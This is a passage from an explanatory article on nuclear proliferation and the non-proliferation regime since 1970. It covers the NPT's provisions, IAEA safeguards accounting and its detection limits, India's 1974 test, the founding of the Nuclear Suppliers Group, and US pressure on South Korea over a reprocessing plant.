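# Nuclear proliferation since 1970 and how well the non-proliferation regime has worked

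## What a bomb requires and what the treaty of 1970 asks

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Since the United States built the first bombs in 1945, governments have tried to slow that spread through secrecy, pressure on allies, export controls, inspections and treaties. The central agreement is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), or NPT, which entered into force on 5 March 1970. Nearly every country belongs to it. Horovitz and Schneider (2026), in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, count 191 parties. Five of them are "nuclear-weapon states" (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and the other 186 have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel also have nuclear weapons today but lack that status. The treaty and the inspections, export controls,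 sanctions and side agreements that have grown up around it make up the non-proliferation regime.

The regime's success is hard to judge because it consists of states not building bombs they might otherwise have built. It helps to know what a state needs to make a bomb and what the treaty's parties promised each other.

### The material

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material to sustain its explosive chain reaction. In practice this means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and neither is found in nature ready for use. Dozens of states have the money, science and engineering to build a bomb, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. For nearly all of them, obtaining the fissile material would be the slow and expensive part.

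Outside analysts even use fissile material to estimate the size of secret arsenals. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace-research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that North Korea may have produced enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads and has probably assembled about 60. An appendix by four specialists from the International Panel on Fissile Materials lists significant enrichment plants in only 14 countries. Eleven of the 14 have plants that the specialists class as civilian, but civilian plants can also be used to enrich uranium for weapons.

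Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent of it, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which does not sustain one. The two differ slightly in weight, so a fast-spinning gas centrifuge can separate them a little, and a plant repeats the step through long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on fuel of up to 5 per cent uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activities, treats 20 per cent as the point where uranium becomes directly usable in weapons, though some researchers think that line too generous. Weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 per cent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 per cent, a plant has to remove about 860 atoms of uranium-238, which leaves 7 in 140. To get from there to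 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 132 more. The effort does not divide in exactly that ratio, but most of it goes into reaching 5 per cent. A country that makes its own reactor fuel has therefore done most of the work towards weapon-grade uranium, and it owns the kind of machines that could do the rest.

Reactors produce plutonium when some of the uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons. The plutonium stays in the intensely radioactive used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239. Used fuel from an ordinary power station yields plutonium with only 50 to 60 per cent, but the SIPRI appendix still classes it as weapon-usable. The civilian case for reprocessing is that the plutonium can be reused as reactor fuel. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium,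 all of it safeguarded or monitored. Of this, 8.6 tonnes are in Japan and the rest is in France and Britain. The IAEA's working figure is that one weapon might be made from 8 kilograms, which makes the stock held in Japan equivalent to more than a thousand weapons.

So the peaceful nuclear industry cannot be cleanly separated from the military one. According to the SIPRI appendix, every state that runs a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce weapon-usable material. A treaty that outlawed this capability would also have outlawed much of nuclear power.

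### What people expected in the 1960s

By early 1963 four states had tested a nuclear bomb: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. On 21 March a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Kennedy said he was "haunted" by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He then raised the possibility that a president in the 1970s would face "a world in which 15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

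Kennedy described a possibility that depended on the test-ban talks, since the NPT did not yet exist. People now usually quote his words as a failed prediction, and CSIS calls it a dire one. Even as a possibility, his numbers were much too high. Counting Israel, six states had nuclear weapons in 1970, compared with the 10 he had feared. India's 1974 test brought the total to seven, while he had feared 15 or 20 by 1975.

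American intelligence analysts were working through the same question country by country. Their estimate of September 1961 reviewed the capabilities of 14 countries, according to Ploughshares' *The Impact of Nuclear Posture on Non-Proliferation*. A later estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, dates from before China's first test and came out in 2026 with fewer redactions. According to The Black Vault's *Cold War Nuclear Assessment Re-Released with Fewer Redactions After Five-Year Review*, the analysts listed the states that could build a bomb but expected politics and security to matter more than ability. That was the better approach, because most states that can build a bomb turn out not to want one enough, which makes a list of capable states a poor forecast.

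Other forecasters shared Kennedy's pessimism. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts by intelligence services and independent experts from the start of the Cold War onwards, and found that most were too pessimistic, especially those by independent experts. If the forecasts were too pessimistic, the gap between Kennedy's 25 nuclear states and today's nine does not measure what the NPT prevented, because some of those states would not have built weapons even without the treaty.

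China's nuclear test in October 1964 surprised both superpowers, according to CSIS, and pushed them to work together on a treaty. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which reported to President Lyndon Johnson in 1965, concluded that a major effort could halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It also warned that other states were unlikely to forgo them indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The NPT reflects both ideas, the second in a much weaker form.

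### The bargain, article by article

The core of the treaty dates from 1961, before China had the bomb, when the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Irish Resolution. It called on states with nuclear weapons not to hand them on and on states without them not to acquire them. Ford, a scholar and former diplomat, traces Articles I and II directly to this resolution in *Evaluating the NPT* (2014). American and Soviet negotiators led the drafting of the treaty, which has eleven short articles (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

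A state's obligations under the treaty depend on whether it counts as a nuclear-weapon state, which Article IX defines as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which means giving up any bombs it has built.

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The ban on help does not apply among the five, so the United States may go on assisting Britain. The word "control" also leaves room for American bombs on allied soil. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 of them are at airbases in Europe, in American custody, for allied aircraft to carry in a war. Parties to the treaty still disagree about that arrangement.

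**Article II** contains the matching promise by non-nuclear-weapon states not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", and not to seek help in making them. The second phrase covers devices intended for peaceful uses such as digging canals, an idea that people took seriously in the 1960s (Article V even promises low-cost access to the benefits of peaceful explosions). More importantly, the article does not ban enriching uranium, separating plutonium or stockpiling either material. Because the ban is on making or acquiring the device, a state can go a long way towards building a bomb before it has clearly broken its promise.

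**Article III** is meant to cover that gap. It obliges non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA checks that the material stays in peaceful use. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. The article also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes, including states outside the treaty, unless safeguards cover the material.

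**Article IV** is part of what the unarmed states got in return. It recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II, and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how. Ford recounts that the negotiators rejected the specific duties to share technology that some governments wanted and settled for vaguer language, which left open whether the right extends to producing fissile material. He prefers the narrow reading, under which states share in nuclear power but not necessarily in the plants that produce fissile material, but he concedes that his side is losing the argument. The broader reading has some support in Article III, which protects trade in equipment for the "processing, use or production of nuclear material for peaceful purposes", a phrase that seems to cover enrichment.

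Article VI contains the treaty's disarmament promise, which is weak. Each party, armed or not, undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no numerical targets and no deadline beyond "an early date". Several countries had pressed for an express link between their own restraint and disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states. The American and Soviet drafters refused. According to Ford, they feared that linking the two would block progress on both.

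Article VIII provided for a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working, and for further conferences at five-year intervals if a majority of parties asks for them. These conferences have become the main forum for disputes over disarmament. The same article makes the treaty nearly impossible to amend. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's governing board, and even then it binds only the states that ratify it. Governments that later found gaps in the rules have therefore had to address them outside the treaty.

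**Article X** lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the events, but it doesn't need anyone's consent. Only North Korea has used the clause. The article also gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, and in May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

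Horovitz and Schneider divide the treaty's bargain into a strategic core and a diplomatic superstructure. The core is mutual restraint, in which each non-nuclear state gives up the bomb because it expects its neighbours to do the same, and the five nuclear powers keep others from joining them. The superstructure, peaceful use and disarmament, was added during the negotiations. This is a persuasive account of why states stay in the treaty, and it fits the drafting history, since no state's duty under Article II depends on another's performance under Article VI. Many non-nuclear states would object that they signed the whole text, and that disarmament was part of what they were promised in return for giving up the bomb.

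The treaty has no court to settle whether a party has cheated, no automatic penalty for cheating, and no inspectorate of its own. It relies on inspectors from the IAEA, a separate organisation. If they find that a state has hidden material, the agency can report a breach of that state's safeguards agreement to the Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states are the permanent members and hold vetoes. The Council may or may not act. Ford notes that no international mechanism exists for finding a state in breach of the NPT itself. He thinks this helps a clever cheat, because third countries wait for an official finding before acting, and the evidence is rarely clear enough to produce one. CSIS accepts that the treaty has no enforcement of its own but thinks critics make too much of this, because governments can use inspection findings to decide when to act and then supply the sanctions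 or force themselves. Both points can be true, but relying on governments makes enforcement depend on who the cheat is and who cares enough to stop it.

### The states that have had nuclear weapons

The test years and warhead estimates below come from Kristensen and Korda. The estimates include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. A test year is only a rough date of acquisition, since a state can have a working bomb for some time before it tests one.

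| State | Acquired (first test, unless noted) | Treaty status | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state, party since 1970 | 5,042 |
| Russia (Soviet Union until 1991) | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state, party since 1970 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state, party since 1970 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined 1992 | 370 |
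| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined 1992 | 620 |
| Israel | Late 1960s; no acknowledged test | Never joined | 90 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined 1985, announced withdrawal 2003 | 60 |
| South Africa | About 1980; no acknowledged test | Dismantled its weapons, joined 1991 | 0 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | 1991; inherited from the Soviet Union | Gave the weapons up, joined 1993–1994 | 0 |

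The last row is debatable because, as Ford points out, the former Soviet republics could not maintain the weapons on their soil and perhaps could not have used them.

Israel's governments neither confirm nor deny that the country has nuclear weapons. American analysts knew of the programme and gave it its own heading, next to China's, in *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*. Israel's plutonium comes from a reactor at Dimona, which it apparently still runs. The SIPRI appendix puts the stock available for weapons at about 870 kilograms, or roughly 109 times the IAEA's 8-kilogram figure, which is consistent with an estimate of 90 warheads. Both numbers are uncertain. The plutonium figure assumes that the reactor has spent part of its time since 1997 making tritium, a form of hydrogen, and without that assumption the stock could be as high as 1,150 kilograms.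 Israel may also have obtained about 300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium illicitly from the United States, in or before 1965.

Israel has not violated the NPT because it never joined. It has no known nuclear explosion before 1967, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to disarm. Horovitz and Schneider count more than 20 states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since the treaty entered into force, of which three have them today: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Israel does not belong on that list because it had the bomb before the treaty took effect.

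## How inspectors account for nuclear material, from 1972

Article III of the NPT leaves the working details of safeguards to an agreement between each state and the IAEA. The agency already had inspection rules when the treaty entered into force. The earliest, from 1961, covered small reactors, and later versions added larger reactors and fuel plants. These rules applied only to particular items, often ones that a foreign supplier had sold on condition of inspection, so a country could have one reactor under safeguards and another that inspectors never entered. Because the NPT had a wider scope, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a new set of rules in April 1971.

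The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153, is the template that comprehensive safeguards agreements under the NPT have followed since 1972. Its stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use for a bomb or for unknown purposes. Inspectors have no power to stop diversion, and their job is to detect it soon enough for governments to act.

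### What the state hands over

The state first sends the IAEA an initial report on all the material that its agreement covers, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. Full safeguards start when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they don't cover mines and ore mills.

The state also supplies design information for each facility, including its purpose, capacity and layout, the route material takes through it, and how the operator measures that material. Inspectors can visit to check that the facility matches this information. For a new plant, the early rules required preliminary design information only 180 days before nuclear material went in. A state could therefore build most of a plant without disclosing it and still comply with the rules.

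The IAEA uses the design information to divide each site into material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves an area, and take stock of what is inside. The operator keeps records for each area, and the state reports changes to the IAEA every month and sends a full balance after each stocktaking. The agency therefore has a figure for how much material should be in each area before an inspector arrives.

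### How much, and how soon

Inspectors need numerical definitions of both "significant quantities" and "timely". The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This amount allows for losses in processing.

The deadlines come from conversion time, the agency's estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal components for a weapon. The agency assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable* quotes the same goal for all "unirradiated direct use material", which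 includes separated plutonium. The goals for used fuel and low-enriched uranium are longer and match the longest conversion times the glossary gives for those materials.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
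| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

As the first two rows show, a state with everything prepared in advance could turn stolen plutonium metal into components in ten days, while the IAEA would detect the theft after a month if it just met its goal. The glossary's estimate excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device, so the real gap is slightly smaller. Even so, detection after a month would give governments little or no warning if the state had prepared well.

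### Checking the books

At an ordinary power reactor, inspectors verify the fuel mostly by counting it, since it comes in separate, solid assemblies. Used fuel gives off a faint blue glow under water, and inspectors use viewing devices that detect this glow to help them tell real assemblies from dummies.

Accounting is harder at bulk-handling facilities, the plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess it, because they handle gas, powder and liquid. Inspectors weigh containers, work out the volume in tanks and measure the radiation the material gives off. They also take samples, which the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria can analyse, and compare the results with the operator's figures.

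They rarely need to measure everything. Suppose a store holds 200 identical cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. A cheat who wants 8 kilograms has to empty four of them. The glossary gives a formula for the number of cans to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of cans, D is the number that the cheat must tamper with, and β is the risk the inspectors accept of missing the theft. If N is 200, D is 4 and β is 10 per cent, they must check 88 cans. The cheat could instead take 200 grams from each of 40 cans. The inspectors would then have to check only 12, but with an instrument precise enough to detect the loss of a tenth of a can's contents. This is why the IAEA combines quick checks on many items with precise measurements on a few.

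INFCIRC/153 also limits inspectors' powers. On routine inspections they may see only agreed "strategic points" and the records. They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week's notice elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced. The state can object to individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany the others. The number and length of visits must be kept to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. A reactor can receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year.

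### The plant with 80 kilograms of doubt

The result of all this checking, for each balance area, is a figure called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant opens the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 45, its books should show 105 kilograms at the end. If the plant measures 104 at stocktaking, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kilogram. MUF is negative when the plant finds more than its books show.

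Where inspectors can count items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. At a bulk-handling plant, the IAEA expects some MUF even from an honest operator, because no scale or sample is perfect and some material sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors there check whether the MUF is larger than measurement error can explain.

A large commercial reprocessing plant can realistically handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. The glossary puts the expected error for this type of plant at 1 per cent, a standard based on operating experience in the 1970s. That is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Because the error is a standard deviation, a plant would report a gap larger than 80 kilograms, in either direction, about one year in three even if no plutonium had been diverted.

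The inspectors have to decide how big an apparent loss should raise the alarm. Suppose they choose 160 kilograms, or two standard deviations, and the measurement errors follow a bell curve. A plant with no theft would then set off a false alarm in about 2.3 per cent of years. If someone removed 8 kilograms, enough for one weapon, the chance of an alarm would rise only to 2.9 per cent. It would be about 16 per cent for a theft of 80 kilograms and 50 per cent for 160 kilograms. It would reach 95 per cent only for a theft of about 290 kilograms, enough for 36 weapons. A lower threshold would catch more thefts but also cause more false alarms.

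Taking stock more often helps somewhat. The plant handles about 670 kilograms a month, and a 1 per cent measurement error on that is less than 7 kilograms. But someone could take a little each month. If the errors are random, they partly cancel over the year and leave an uncertainty of about 23 kilograms. If they come from a scale that always reads slightly wrong, they add up to the same 80 kilograms as before, because repeating a measurement does not remove a constant bias. Real plants have both kinds of error. Frequent stocktaking also interrupts production, and INFCIRC/153 requires inspectors to avoid "undue interference" in the operation of facilities.

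More inspectors would not close the gap either, and the agreement limits how much routine inspection the IAEA can do. For plants with plutonium, the yearly cap rises with the square root of the amount handled. The cap for the plant in the example is generous, at about 2,700 person-days, but a plant twice its size could receive only about 40 per cent more.

The problem arises mostly at large plants, because the uncertainty grows with the amount of material handled. At the same 1 per cent error, a plant that handled 800 kilograms of plutonium a year would have an uncertainty of one significant quantity. Accounting is easier at enrichment plants, because the expected error is only 0.2 per cent and a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium is larger, at 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Such a plant could process 37.5 tonnes of uranium-235 a year before its uncertainty reached that amount. The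 bigger worry at an enrichment plant is that the operator will secretly feed in undeclared uranium or enrich to a higher level than declared, and a balance of the declared material may not show either.

### Seals, cameras and the critics

Since the accounts cannot rule out the theft of enough material for several weapons, inspectors also try to detect removal as it happens. They use containment and surveillance, which INFCIRC/153 calls "important complementary measures", and have to rely on them heavily in a large plutonium plant.

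Containment means walls, containers and seals. Once inspectors have measured a can of plutonium and sealed it, they can rely on that measurement as long as the seal is intact. Some seals have a fibre-optic loop and keep an electronic log of every opening. Surveillance means cameras and other devices that record activity when no inspector is present. Radiation monitors at doorways can detect plutonium on its way out, and at some reactors automatic counters register each bundle of used fuel as it leaves the core. A camera can record someone carrying a container through the wrong door even when inspectors can't tell whether the plant holds 8,000 kilograms of material or 8,080.

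Critics have doubted for decades that this is enough. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the best-known early case in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Miller showed how technical and political obstacles limited the IAEA at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. The centre wants the agency to put more effort into basic accountancy at declared plants. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) went further, concluding that the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time and calling for a halt to the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.

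Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) faults the IAEA's priorities as well as its instruments. The agency's statute directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and INFCIRC/153 requires that safeguards not hamper a state's economic development. The texts support this criticism. Governments that wanted a nuclear industry wrote the inspection rules and limited the inspectors' powers.

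The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that the probability of detecting a diversion hidden in the MUF is low when a plant's throughput is very large. It says that absolute assurance is impossible and that it offers "credible assurances" instead. Its analysts also look for trends in the MUF over several years, since honest errors should not keep indicating a loss, and they check the operator's measurements against their own. Anyone diverting material would have to evade the accounts, the seals and the cameras, and the risk of being caught by any of them is supposed to deter the attempt.

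This answer is reasonable but hard to test. The IAEA describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", so outsiders cannot easily judge how much assurance the combined system provides. Relying on cameras to make up for weak accounts is also somewhat circular. A broken seal or a blank stretch of video does not prove that material is missing, so the agency settles such cases by measuring the material again. That works well for one can in a store, but in the middle of a large process line the new measurement is subject to the same error that the cameras were supposed to compensate for. The critics are right that accountancy alone cannot meet the IAEA's goal at the largest plutonium plants, but their case is weaker if they infer from this that a state could safely plan on stealing from one.

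### The size of the inspectorate's job

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. That averages a little over two per location, but the agency concentrates on the places with the most sensitive material.

The 190 states do not all have the same obligations. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, still have agreements of the older kind that cover only particular items. The five nuclear-weapon states have volunteered some civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. These five states made the offer partly to reassure other countries that inspections would not put those countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

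The agency could not reach a conclusion about every state. It did so for 175, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures in countries with very little nuclear material, probably explains part of the shortfall. Under the original 1974 version, such a country did not have to send an initial report or admit inspectors. The IAEA's board recognised this as a weakness in 2005 and offered a stricter text, but some states have kept the old one. The IAEA (2025) told its members that it can no longer draw conclusions about those states.

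Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA and each member state pay their own expenses, and the IAEA also pays for any additional measurements or samples its inspectors request. Closer checking therefore costs the agency money, and the governments that approve its budget are largely the ones it inspects. Some years ago the IAEA complained that funding for safeguards had not kept pace with demand. Massimo Aparo, who heads its safeguards department, expects the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

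### Inspectors checked what states declared

The 1972 procedures all begin with the state's own declarations. The initial report determines what inspectors count, the design information determines which buildings they enter, and the strategic points determine where they may go inside them. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare list the ways a state could obtain material for a bomb and identify diversion from declared facilities as the only one that traditional safeguards were designed to detect.

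On paper, the IAEA had more authority than this. INFCIRC/153 gives it the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. It also provides for special inspections at other locations if the agency finds the state's information inadequate. But the inspectors first had to consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If it refused, they had to go to the Board of Governors or arbitration, unless the board decided the matter was urgent and called on the state to act. They also needed grounds for requesting access, which routine visits to declared plants were unlikely to provide.

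The arrangement made sense in 1971 because secret enrichment and reprocessing plants looked expensive and difficult to build, and governments with large nuclear industries did not want foreign inspectors moving freely around their countries. But it meant that the strictest checks applied to material a state had already declared. A government could keep perfect accounts at its declared plants while building a second, secret set, as Iraq tried to do in the 1980s.

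## India's 1974 test, export controls and American pressure on allies

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied on little more than India's promise to use it peacefully. International inspectors did not track the fuel after it left the core, so India, unlike Iraq, had no need to deceive them.

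CIRUS started up in 1960 and ran on natural uranium. A reactor of this type needs heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to keep the chain reaction going. The United States supplied the heavy water, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). Indian engineers separated the plutonium from the used fuel in their own plant on the same site.

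The explosion broke no treaty that India had signed. India had refused to join the NPT, and the 1963 treaty it had joined bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. India's only relevant promises were in its supply agreements with Canada and the United States, which limited it to peaceful uses. Indian officials maintained that a nuclear explosion could be a peaceful use, for instance in mining or moving earth.

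The United States had rejected this argument before the test. In November 1970 it warned India that using the plutonium in an explosive would be incompatible with their agreements, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. India replied that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but could use the technology for any peaceful purpose. The American position makes more technical sense, since a nuclear device that can excavate a harbour can also be used as a weapon. The NPT's ban also covers devices meant for peaceful purposes, but the treaty did not bind India.

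The test surprised Washington, and an official post-mortem criticised the intelligence agencies for "waffling judgments" and for failing to follow up leads. A CIA estimate from later in 1974, now declassified, found that support for the NPT was eroding and that faith in its power to stop the spread of nuclear weapons was falling. After the treaty's first review conference in 1975, the agency saw little that anyone could do to strengthen either the treaty or safeguards. This was too gloomy. Ten years later the CIA could report that no new nuclear power was known to have emerged since India's test. (South Africa had by then built bombs in secret, so the record was slightly worse than it looked.)

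Most governments responded mildly, but Canada was angry. It suspended its nuclear supply agreements and did not resume some of them for a decade.

### The sellers organise

Exporters had already started working to close a gap in the treaty. Article III requires safeguards on exports of specialised nuclear equipment but does not list the equipment. A committee of exporting states, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, drew up a list. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

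The Zangger Committee's list had two weaknesses, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). It covered equipment and materials but not technology, so a company could sell the know-how for an enrichment plant without triggering safeguards. And France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the NPT and did not belong to the committee. Two months before India's test, American officials warned that other sellers might ignore the list if they feared that France would sell the same goods without safeguards.

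Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, had been dismissive of the NPT. After the test he told Canada's foreign minister that America's own safeguards on India had been "lousy". In August he approved talks among nuclear suppliers, choosing a small, discreet meeting over a large public conference. The French worried about joining a group that other countries would see as a "cartel" of nuclear haves. To bring them in, Kissinger agreed that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone.

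The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in April 1975, when Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London.

The suppliers' main dispute was over how much a buyer should have to open to inspection. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, which would require a country buying even one reactor to put all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. France would accept safeguards only on the items sold and the material produced with them. It objected that Canada's rule would effectively impose NPT obligations on states that had rejected the treaty, as France itself had. Kissinger did not want to lose France's cooperation, and Canada gave way.

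The guidelines that the seven completed in November 1975 commit suppliers to:

- obtain the buyer's assurance that it will not use the goods for any nuclear explosive, peaceful or otherwise;
- sell items on the trigger list, which now included enrichment and reprocessing know-how, only under IAEA safeguards;
- require physical protection for the material and plants;
- use "restraint" in selling sensitive technology such as reprocessing, and consult one another on difficult cases.

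The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines do not have the force of international law. Each government applies them through its own export laws, so a company that ships a listed item without a licence breaks its own country's law. Governments have a commercial reason to ignore the guidelines, because a buyer refused by one country can go to another. Members try to remove that incentive by telling each other which sales they have refused, so that the others can turn down the same buyer, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A government that goes ahead anyway faces complaints from other members but no formal penalty. The group now has 48 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

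George Vest, the American official who had led much of the work, thought the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own. They also left out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The group did not add controls on these goods until 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

The US Congress wrote firmer rules into American law. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without strict international controls. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 tightened the rule for reprocessing and extended the cut-off to non-nuclear-weapon states that set off a nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to such states. As a result, the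 United States stopped supplying fuel to the power station it had built at Tarapur in India, and France took over the supply in 1982. An exporter that demanded more than its competitors could lose a customer without changing that customer's policy.

### South Korea's French plant, 1975–1976

Since the new group had no power over contracts that France had already signed, the United States had to stop the most worrying one by pressing the buyer, its ally South Korea. The South Korean president, Park Chung-hee, had begun to doubt American protection after Washington decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country.

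In 1972 South Korea sought reprocessing technology from American and Japanese companies, met American opposition and turned to France, according to Choi and Lee's *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (2024). In April 1975 it signed a contract with the French firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a small reprocessing plant, and it ratified the NPT the same month. Jang, in *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime*, argues that the decisive pressure to ratify came from Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor and made ratification a condition of the sale.

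By then, American intelligence had concluded that Park was pursuing nuclear weapons. In June he told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if the United States withdrew its nuclear umbrella. That summer the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, began asking Korean ministers to cancel the plant.

Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, follows the argument through declassified cables. On 8 September the acting foreign minister refused, saying that the plant was for study only and that Japan was doing the same without having ratified the NPT. The Koreans kept returning to the comparison with Japan, which was buying a much larger plant from France, and Sneider reported that it "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". He replied that Japan did not border North Korea. This was a reasonable strategic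 distinction, but the treaty does not treat its members differently on that basis.

In October American officials told the Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, two and a half times the IAEA's figure for one weapon. He admitted the point was "devastating", but his government refused again on 23 October.

South Korea had not broken any rules. The IAEA's board had approved safeguards for the plant in September, and the Koreans offered to let Americans inspect it as well. Myron Kratzer, a senior State Department official, said inspection was not the issue. Washington objected to any plutonium plant in South Korea, because a government could expel the inspectors and keep the plant.

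Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, a memorandum to Kissinger dated 18 November, set out the available pressure. The United States could:

- withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, South Korea's second American-built power reactor;
- refuse to let South Korea reprocess American-supplied fuel;
- warn that future nuclear cooperation was at risk.

The memorandum proposed no threat to the military alliance. It recorded a dissent from the department's science bureau, which asked how far the United States could legitimately go in pressing an NPT party to give up a small plant that looked consistent with peaceful use. On 2 December, Kissinger chose to apply more pressure.

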